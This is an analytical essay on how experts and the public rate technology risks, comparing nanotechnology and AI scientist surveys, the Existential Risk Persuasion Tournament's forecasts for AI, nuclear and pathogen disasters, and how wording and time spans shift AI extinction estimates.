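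### Designers, safety scientists and regulators

The most useful nanotechnology survey for thinking about AI may be one that sampled only experts. In *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues reported on a 2010 survey of 404 US and Canadian experts, whom they grouped into those who developed nanomaterials, those who studied the materials' effects on health and the environment, and those who worked in government agencies that assess or regulate them.

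Sixty-one percent of the developers said that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44 percent of the health and environment scientists and 28 percent of the regulators. Including those who thought the benefits somewhat greater raises the figures to 81, 66 and 58 percent, a majority of each group. The developers' average score differed from those of the other two groups, which were not significantly different from each other.

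This is a large spread within one field, and it runs in the direction we would expect from the stake and closeness criteria. AI has a similar spread, with attendees at the existential security summit giving a median of 25 percent and ordinary AI authors giving 10. Comparing AI safety specialists with nanomaterial developers would not show that AI is the more worrying field, because nanotechnology's own safety scientists were also less enthusiastic than its developers.

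It is less clear why the developers were more positive. They might have known the materials better, wanted their work to be welcome, or never had to look at toxicology data. Only 16 percent of the developers replied, about half the rate in the other two groups, so those who answered may not be typical. Beaudrie's team also found that experts who saw more risk in technology in general saw more in nanotechnology, the same tendency that the nuclear researchers tried to subtract.

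A rival theory is that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step away, because they know how it was put together. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for this idea and conclude that AI fits it, since researchers' hopes and fears are more varied than the public debate suggests.

The nanotechnology experts don't fit it well. Developers were the least likely to answer "don't know" when asked to weigh benefits and risks, at 11 percent, compared with 16 percent of the safety scientists and 23 percent of the regulators. O'Donovan's evidence on AI is also fairly indirect, because it shows a wide range of opinion among researchers, who could disagree with one another while each feels quite certain.

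### A similar survey of AI scientists

The closest equivalent for AI is a survey by Luye Bao at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the 2007 nanotechnology work was also based. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) is the resulting dissertation, and Scheufele sat on its committee. Bao searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for AI papers from 2010 to 2020 and emailed 29,655 of their US-based corresponding authors in the spring of 2022. Of these, 2,352 (8 percent) sent usable replies, and the analysis covers 2,199.

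Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring about five benefits and five harms, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao took the questions from a 2020 survey of 2,700 US adults, which Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, had used to divide the public into groups with different attitudes. That makes it possible to compare the two sets of answers item by item:

| AI will... | AI scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
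|---|---|---|
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |
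| displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |

AI scientists expected much more good from their technology than the public did, and about as much harm. Their ratings of the five benefits averaged nearly a full point higher than the public's, while both groups' ratings of the five harms averaged 4.6.

Among the scientists, expecting benefits had almost nothing to do with expecting harms. Many therefore expected plenty of both. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a new analysis of the survey in the Journal of Risk Research in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues report its results. It sorts people into five groups according to the pattern of their answers, as Bao's dissertation had done by a slightly different statistical method. All figures in the table are percentages:

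| Attitude to AI | AI scientists, 2025 article | US public, 2025 article | AI scientists, 2022 dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 | 41 |
| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6 | 4.4 | 23 |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 9.5 | 25.3 | 21 |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8 | 45.9 | 9 |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2 | 3.1 | 6 |

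AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent, and the share who were ambivalent stays close to 41 percent in both analyses. The share of sceptics, however, falls from 21 to 9.5 percent and the ambiguous group triples, although the scientists and their answers are the same. The dissertation first reduced the seven-point answers to three levels, which may have pushed people with middling views into firmer categories. The estimated share of sceptics therefore depends heavily on the statistical method.

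In this survey, "high risks" means that an ambivalent scientist thinks AI will probably displace workers and give some people too much power. None of the ten items mentions deaths or extinction, so the same scientist might put the chance of extinction at zero or at 30 percent.

### How well the surveys match

Bao's sampling method is close to the one Scheufele's team used for nanotechnology. Both found authors through the Web of Science's publisher and surveyed only the US, and Bao notes that researchers have sampled synthetic biologists in the same way. The main difference is that Scheufele's team kept only authors with several citations, while Bao included authors with even one AI paper. As a result, only 48 percent of Bao's respondents worked in computer and information science, and 19 percent were in medical sciences. Some of those in medical sciences must be people who use AI to read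 scans and would not think of themselves as building it.

The surveys' response rates differ widely, at 8 percent for AI and 40 percent for nanotechnology. Their questions overlap only partly. Both surveys cover jobs, health benefits, national security and the economy, and the nanotechnology item on privacy resembles the AI item on personal liberties. But nanotechnologists said whether they agreed that a harm might happen, while AI scientists rated its likelihood on a seven-point scale, so we can't compare their answers directly. We can still check whether the experts in each field saw more or less risk than the public, because that only requires the questions to match within the field.

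Even Bao's comparison is imperfect for AI, because its two samples answered two years apart, both before the release of ChatGPT. Bao lists the two-year gap as a limitation and suggests that public opinion may have shifted in the meantime.

Synthetic biologists are the closest group by the five criteria, but the evidence on them adds the least. Howell and colleagues compared them with the public in a 2020 book chapter, which Bao cites as an example of the usual finding that the public sees higher risks and lower benefits than experts do. Without the percentages or the exact risks, synthetic biology can only count as one more field where experts were less worried than the public. It would be useful to know whether the risks included an engineered pandemic.

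In Bao's data, life scientists saw the most risk in nuclear waste, a technology that physicists and engineers had built. They saw slightly less risk in AI than computer scientists did, and slightly less benefit. The gap in risk is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale and narrowly misses Bao's threshold for significance, so I wouldn't conclude much from it. But it doesn't support the idea that the people closest to AI worry least about it.

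The link between politics and perceived risk also differed between groups. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that growing concern about new technologies among some elite groups was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of how risky legislators, but not scientists, thought nuclear waste was. Among Bao's AI scientists, conservatives saw somewhat less risk and more benefit than liberals. The effect is modest, since politics, age, news habits and everything else Bao measured together explain about 10 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

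### Do AI researchers break the pattern?

In these surveys, experts usually see more benefit and less risk than the public does. AI scientists clearly see more benefit. Whether they also see less risk depends on whether the question is about risks alone or about the balance between risks and benefits.

Like experts in other fields, AI researchers appear more optimistic than the public about the balance of their technology's risks and benefits. O'Donovan's team compared its international sample of AI researchers with an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Only 9 percent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, which fewer than 1 percent of researchers believed, compared with 36 percent of the public. *Experts and the public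 have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent German-led study that also found experts more optimistic.

The gap nearly disappears when surveys ask only about harms. Bao's two groups gave almost identical ratings. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that experts and the American public were both highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information.

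The apparent departure may come from the choice of harms. Nuclear waste and nanomaterials threaten people through radiation and toxicity, and a specialist might know that a particular dose is harmless. Many of the listed AI harms involve inequality, power and liberty, which a computer scientist has no special reason to find less troubling than anyone else does.

Job loss provides a partial check because surveys in both fields asked about it. Nanotechnologists worried less than the public about lost jobs, while AI scientists thought displacement just as likely as the public did. This points to a real difference between the fields, which makes sense because AI is more likely than nanotechnology to replace workers. But Pew found that the public worried more about job loss than AI experts did. Both results can be true, because Bao asked how likely displacement was and Pew asked about concern.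 An expert may expect many jobs to disappear but worry less because they assume that new ones will appear or that their own is safe.

AI researchers are about as worried as the public about the ordinary social harms of AI, and perhaps a little more worried than experts in other fields tend to be. This finding is much milder than the claim that they fear their technology more than any other profession fears its own.

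O'Donovan and colleagues go further and treat their results as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. They asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 11 percent. I don't think the 3 percent figure is enough to support their conclusion. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance still doesn't expect it to happen, and might reasonably name fraud or unemployment first. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent, and about human disempowerment, at 1 percent. Together, the three categories make up at most about 8 percent of answers, which is still a small minority and shows that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think of first.

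The closest parallel in another field to questions about extinction-scale harm is an item on self-replicating robots in the 2007 nanotechnology survey. Tiny machines that copy themselves without limit were nanotechnology's best-known doomsday story. *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary by the US government's nanotechnology programme (NNI), reports that about one in ten members of the public and about one in twenty researchers considered such "nanobots" a risk. It was the lowest-rated risk on the list.

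That one in twenty, which is easy to confuse with the 5 percent from AI, means that about 95 percent of nanotechnologists did not call their field's doomsday scenario a risk at all. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about three quarters of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 1 percent or more, and half gave it at least 10 percent. The questions are too different for an exact comparison. A nanotechnologist pressed for a number might have offered 1 percent rather than zero, and the nanotechnologists weren't told that the robots would kill anyone. Still, this contrast is the best sign in these surveys that AI researchers take their own field's worst case more seriously than people in another young field took theirs.

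## Specialists on AI, nuclear and biological risks asked the same questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Specialists on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats estimated the probability of disasters of the same size by the same dates. This is the closest available equivalent to giving several fields the same questionnaire, although most of the specialists seem to have been people who study dangers, unlike the engineers in the aeroplane comparison.

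The forecasts are history by now. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote up the strongest arguments for higher and lower numbers. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

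The institute could not reward a correct prediction of human extinction after the fact, and it did not want to wait until 2100 to score the other forecasts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say about dates after 2030, and they scored better the closer they came. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

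The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as a given cause killing more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. "Extinction" meant that humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Both thresholds are very high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the results, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since even the Black Death took decades to kill about a fifth of the world. The definitions also leave out the disempowerment in AI Impacts' question, so AI systems taking permanent control of eight billion living people would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction.

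### The medians

The table compares each specialist group's answers about its own hazard with the superforecasters' answers. The last column is the specialists' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Hazard | Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI | Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
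| Nuclear weapons | Extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | Catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | Catastrophe | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogens | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |

About 30 AI specialists answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports nuclear medians from 13 specialists, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports pathogen medians from only seven.

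AI specialists gave the highest figures for both outcomes. Someone who looked only at the third column would conclude that they are the most alarmed of the three professions, and the aeroplane comparison relies on the same kind of inference.

The superforecasters did not dismiss AI, despite their low estimates of its risk. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, and only when asked to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded relative to its size.

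### A larger hazard or gloomier specialists?

The AI specialists' median for extinction is about five and a half times the nuclear specialists'. Most informed people may judge AI the likelier cause of extinction, or people who specialise in AI risk may give higher numbers than others would for the same hazard. The specialists' answers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because each group's median is for a different danger.

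The superforecasters help because the same people judged every hazard, which makes them a shared yardstick. If they also put AI far above nuclear weapons, the difference between the specialists probably reflects the hazards. If they don't, it has more to do with the specialists. The arithmetic splits the gap into two parts:

AI specialists ÷ nuclear specialists = (superforecasters on AI ÷ superforecasters on nuclear) × (AI ratio ÷ nuclear ratio)

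AI specialists' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 5.45 times nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters also put the risk from AI higher, by a factor of 5.14, so nearly all of the gap between the two groups of specialists also appears in outsiders' estimates. The remaining factor is only 1.06, which means that AI specialists were hardly gloomier than nuclear specialists when each group is compared with superforecasters.

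For catastrophe the result is almost the reverse. Superforecasters considered an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one (0.53 times). AI specialists still gave a figure roughly 1.5 times as high as nuclear specialists did (0.53 × 2.8), because the ratio of specialists' to superforecasters' estimates was 2.8 times as high for AI as for nuclear risk. AI specialists do look unusually pessimistic on this outcome.

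Comparing the groups by subtraction instead of division would give a different impression. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and by that measure AI specialists stand out on extinction too. But division is better for identifying unusually pessimistic specialists, because a difference in percentage points also depends on the size of the risk. A group whose estimates were always double everyone else's would be 4 points higher on a 4 percent risk but only 0.1 points higher on a 0.1 percent risk.

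The near-tie on extinction holds only for 2100. For 2050, the ratios of specialists' to superforecasters' estimates are about 37 for AI and 12 for nuclear weapons, and for 2030 they are 200 and 20. AI specialists apparently disagreed with the superforecasters more about how soon AI might kill everyone than about whether it ever would.

A survey after the tournament gives some support to this. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070:

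| Estimate | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The first row differs slightly from the main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey. Assuming that the technology arrives narrows the gap a little, and extending the period by another century narrows it much more. The comparison isn't exact, since the follow-up question asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause. Still, a twofold disagreement about the next two centuries is much smaller than the disagreement in the headline figures.

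Biological specialists put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times as high as superforecasters did. That would make AI specialists seem less pessimistic by comparison, but seven biological specialists are too few to support that conclusion. Their other answers also fit poorly with such pessimism. Their median forecast was zero attacks with biological weapons killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected a small fraction of one. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes to disaster, or that the specialists may have had in mind routes that the tournament left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

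### What the yardstick assumes

Dividing the specialists' estimates by the superforecasters' allows a fair comparison between fields only if the superforecasters' answers are off by about the same factor for each hazard. If their answers were ten times too low for every hazard, the comparison would still hold. If they were too low only for AI, the AI ratio would be too high, and AI specialists would look alarmist even if their own estimates were correct.

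Superforecasters may have underestimated AI, since they earned their reputation on questions closer to nuclear diplomacy than to machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more concerned about AI than most, recalled in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes that many of his colleagues saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from differing views of how powerful it would become this century. AI has since advanced much faster than someone expecting another disappointment would have predicted. That doesn't prove the specialists right about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions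 it scored.

The benchmark also has to be independent of the people it measures. Discussion could have brought the groups' views closer and hidden a real difference. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite the incentives to persuade.

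Participants debated the AI and nuclear questions and gave written reasons, but the institute asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament. Its funders worried that participants might spread dangerous ideas while arguing about how a pathogen could kill billions.

These comparisons are less reliable because the probabilities are so small. If the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens had been 0.02 percent instead of 0.01, the ratio would have been 50, and few people can intuitively tell those two probabilities apart. Answer format also matters. In a parallel survey of the public, people gave far lower extinction estimates when they answered in odds.

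### People who give high numbers for everything

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. The institute calls the estimates "highly correlated across topics." A profession's estimate of the risk from its own technology therefore partly reflects how its members answer questions about disaster in general.

Nuclear specialists and experts on other subjects both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 percent, twice the superforecasters' figure, so special knowledge of nuclear weapons can't explain the difference. Such knowledge might matter more for estimates of nuclear extinction risk, which nuclear specialists put at 0.55 percent and experts on other subjects at 0.19 percent. But specialists in existential risk as a whole gave 0.7 percent, the highest of the three, so a professional interest in existential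 risk may have raised estimates as much as knowledge of nuclear weapons did.

AI specialists' estimates of AI risk could be high in the same way. The ratio of their estimates to superforecasters' can't show whether this is true, because it compares different people. Testing this would require an adjustment within each person's answers, like the one in the nuclear waste survey.

However, estimates for different hazards can be correlated without bias. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make pathogens should give higher estimates for both risks, and so should someone who thinks governments will handle every crisis badly. Part of the correlation could also come from combining experts with superforecasters, because the experts gave higher figures for almost everything. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100,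 while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 percent.

People with high estimates were also worse at guessing what others thought. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. The five AI specialists who best predicted others' forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI specialists as a whole and 0.38 percent for superforecasters.

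The good reciprocal scores of those five may have little to do with being right about 2100. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know one another's opinions.

### Who the experts were

This bears directly on what engineers think only if the experts resembled engineers, and most seem not to have. Williams describes the 14 people whom the institute classed as biological risk experts, half of whom answered the survey behind the table. The 14 included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, two advisers and a professor, with some holding more than one role. Six specialised in health security. Only one worked in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering, so probably at most two spent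 their days altering organisms.

The nuclear group is harder to describe because the institute does not disclose participants' employers or jobs. Its questions covered weapons and deliberately left out accidents at power plants and fuel facilities, the failures reactor engineers know about. Even if all 13 members were reactor engineers, they would have been answering outside their field. The group's 8 percent figure is about war between states, so it can't be used as the nuclear industry's estimate of the danger from nuclear power.

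The AI group was not a sample of AI builders either. McCluskey "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he met only a fraction of the participants. Analysts had sorted applicants into fields by their publications and work history, so the AI group could include people who write about AI policy but have never trained a model.

Recruitment probably raised the risk estimates as well. The tournament recruited partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers regard existential risk as one of the world's most important problems. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19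 percent of the superforecasters. Williams expects the biological group to have been more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference would be.

If the tournament recruited every field's experts through the same channels, the resulting bias might partly cancel out when the fields are compared. The tournament would then be a fair test of whether specialists in AI risk give higher numbers than specialists in nuclear war or pandemics. Its AI specialists put extinction at 3 percent, lower than the 5 or 10 percent from the ordinary AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The tournament's narrower definition and 2100 deadline may explain the difference, but it also makes it hard to attribute AI Impacts' figures to a sample full of safety specialists.

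### Later forecasts

The institute has since repeated parts of this work with different groups. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, a much better sample than the tournament's seven. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if large language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

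The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on that test within months of the survey. Experts and superforecasters had expected this to take until 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the annual risk at the higher figure. A model that does well on a test may not be able to help anyone cause an epidemic, but the fivefold increase shows how hard it is to separate biological risk from AI risk. A biologist's estimate of biological risk is now partly an estimate about AI, so the two fields' answers can rise together without either group becoming more pessimistic by temperament.

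The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel on AI made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results from May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10 percent if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

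The 10 percent, which assumes rapid progress, is still slightly below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 without that assumption. These are different people, and the 2022 group was unusually close to the existential risk community, so the difference doesn't establish that experts have become less worried. But the expert figure has not clearly risen after four years of rapid progress.

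The panel's clearest comparison between experts and superforecasters concerns a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median AI expert gave this a 62 percent chance, slightly below the median superforecaster's 70 percent, while the public gave it only 35 percent. Superforecasters may have become more worried since 2022, or the two groups may never have disagreed much about harms of this size. The second explanation would fit Karger and colleagues' finding that strong AI-risk proponents were extreme only in their long-range forecasts.

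To correct for people who give high numbers for everything, the institute divided each person's estimate for an AI catastrophe by the same person's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. A pessimist and an optimist can give the same share, so it is a better guide than the raw percentages to how AI experts rank their own field among the world's dangers. The share still depends on what each person counts as an AI catastrophe. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

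## How wording, time span and units change the comparison

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) puts differently worded questions to people from one field, whereas the forecasting tournament put the same question to different groups. The ESPAI results therefore give some idea of how much wording alone can change an answer about extinction.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked nearly every respondent two questions about outcomes on that scale. One told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other came near the end of the survey and asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. It had three versions, and each person saw only one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results:

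| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

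The medians look steady, but the mean for an "extremely bad" effect is little more than half the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. If anything, it should be higher, because the phrase covers other disasters besides extinction and the question assumes that the most dangerous kind of machine exists. The answer format may explain the gap, since a respondent whose five numbers must add up to 100 can raise the probability of disaster only by lowering another. This is a guess, because AI Impacts did not assign the two formats at random.

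### What random assignment can test

AI Impacts assigned the three versions of the extinction question at random, so the groups who saw them should be alike, on average, in seniority, employer and temperament. Any difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording.

The mean for loss of control was 3.2 points higher than the mean for AI advances in general. Based on the spread of answers that AI Impacts reports, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is illogical, because people rated the narrower outcome as more probable. The same gap appeared in 2022, but the groups were much smaller then, so it could easily have been chance. Perhaps naming a cause gives people a story to imagine, which makes the outcome feel more likely.

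Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

It also cannot test the effect of anything the three versions share. All three require a percentage and combine extinction with disempowerment. If either feature raises the answers, it raises them in every group. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster. This uncertainty matters in a comparison with aircraft engineers, whose worst case is that people die.

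Wording changes the answers to other questions in the same survey far more than the few points it changes answers to the extinction question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the newest round, respondents saw a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2042, but of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2098, though these are nearly the same event. In 2023, the 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when AI Impacts supplied probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when it supplied years and asked for probabilities.

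### Naming one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues got their best-known result by asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a percentage. They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

The 3.4 percent doesn't correct ESPAI's medians of 5 and 10 percent, because it is a share of people, while the medians are of probabilities that people gave. Suppose a hundred researchers all put extinction at 10 percent and a flood of convincing fake news at 90 percent. Their answers to the open question would depend on what they took "most worries you" to mean. If they each named the harm they most expect, 0 percent would mention extinction, but if they named the harm with the greatest expected loss of life, 100 percent would.

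A person who really believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would probably find it hard to worry more about anything else, so it is fair to suspect that many respondents are not firmly committed to their percentages. But this doesn't show that ESPAI surveyed unusual people, because its own respondents were also more concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

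The open answers also depend on whether people expect artificial general intelligence to arrive, since researchers who doubt it will have little reason to worry about it. Among O'Donovan's respondents who considered it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. In the same two groups, 2 percent and 10 percent named hype.

### The dispute over ESPAI's questions

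O'Donovan and colleagues complain that ESPAI treats researchers as having special insight into the future and leaves them no room to describe risk in their own terms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American in early 2024 that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

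Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the *FAQ* she adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about it, and that even rough guesses can refute this. She also points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

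ESPAI's results give little evidence that the assumption Dietterich dislikes inflated the answers. Only the question about long-run effects contains it, and that question had a lower mean than the three that asked directly about extinction. Mentioning lost control raised the estimates, so supplying a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, might well have raised them too. His complaint about vagueness is still a good one, because two people who both answer 5 percent may have quite different machines in mind.

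Grace can concede Dietterich's point about risk analysis, because she only needs the percentages to show what researchers think.

### Asking for odds of one in X

The most striking evidence that wording could be responsible for the percentages is an experiment in Karger and colleagues' 2023 report on the forecasting tournament. The researchers asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under another wording. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into one in 20 million.

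The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it's unclear which change caused the difference in answers. The lightning example may have anchored the answers at a low number. If the examples had included the one-in-six chance of dying at Russian roulette, the answers might have been much higher.

Grace doubts that the effect explains ESPAI. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001 percent, but who felt obliged to write a whole number, would choose 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also wrote 10 percent or 50 percent, and it would be strange if they meant tiny probabilities. As far as she knows, only this one experiment has found the effect, and even if others repeat it, the low answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. People who have thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines have probably also come across other rare dangers,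 yet their estimates are similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who have thought about it less.

The last argument is the weakest. People who find the risk negligible tend to stop thinking about it, so some of those who have thought about it a lot were already worried when they started. The argument from the other answers is better, although some people write 50 percent to mean that they have no idea. AI researchers also have more quantitative training than the average graduate, which might protect them from the effect, but nobody seems to have checked.

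This uncertainty is serious for a comparison between professions. Reliability engineers usually think in terms of one failure in so many hours or flights. If a survey asked them for odds and AI researchers for percentages, the formats alone might create a gap. Phrasing in this experiment produced a difference much larger than several thousandfold, which would normally seem too large for phrasing to produce.

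### Per century, per year, per flight

Time spans cause trouble even when everyone answers in percentages. Suppose the chance of disaster is the same every year. Call the yearly chance *h* and the chance over the whole period *p*. The probability of getting through *T* years safely is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which must equal 1 − *p*. Rearranging gives:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

Ten percent over 100 years is therefore about 0.105 percent a year. The table applies the formula to that figure and to three others:

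| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, ESPAI's 2023 median for the next 100 years | 100 years | 0.051% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 10%, for illustration | 100 years | 0.105% | 1 in 950 |
| 10%, Hubinger's lower bound for the next decade | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 in 95 |
| 10%, if the period ends with the 2020s | 3.3 years | 3.1% | 1 in 32 |

A 10 percent risk over a decade implies ten times the yearly risk of 10 percent over a century. If Hubinger's yearly risk continued for 100 years, the total risk would be about 65 percent. The last row shows that if "this decade" in the Los Angeles Times summary means the 2020s, the yearly risk triples even though the total stays at 10 percent.

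The formula can't convert answers to ESPAI's general question about AI advances, because that question has no deadline. The median answer in the newest round was 10 percent. A constant yearly risk that continued forever would eventually make disaster certain, so an answer of 10 percent only makes sense if the danger passes at some point, perhaps because people learn to control the systems. Even with a deadline, assuming a constant risk is a simplification. Many respondents presumably connect the danger with the arrival of much more capable machines, so their 10 percent might reflect some years of low risk followed by a few very dangerous ones.

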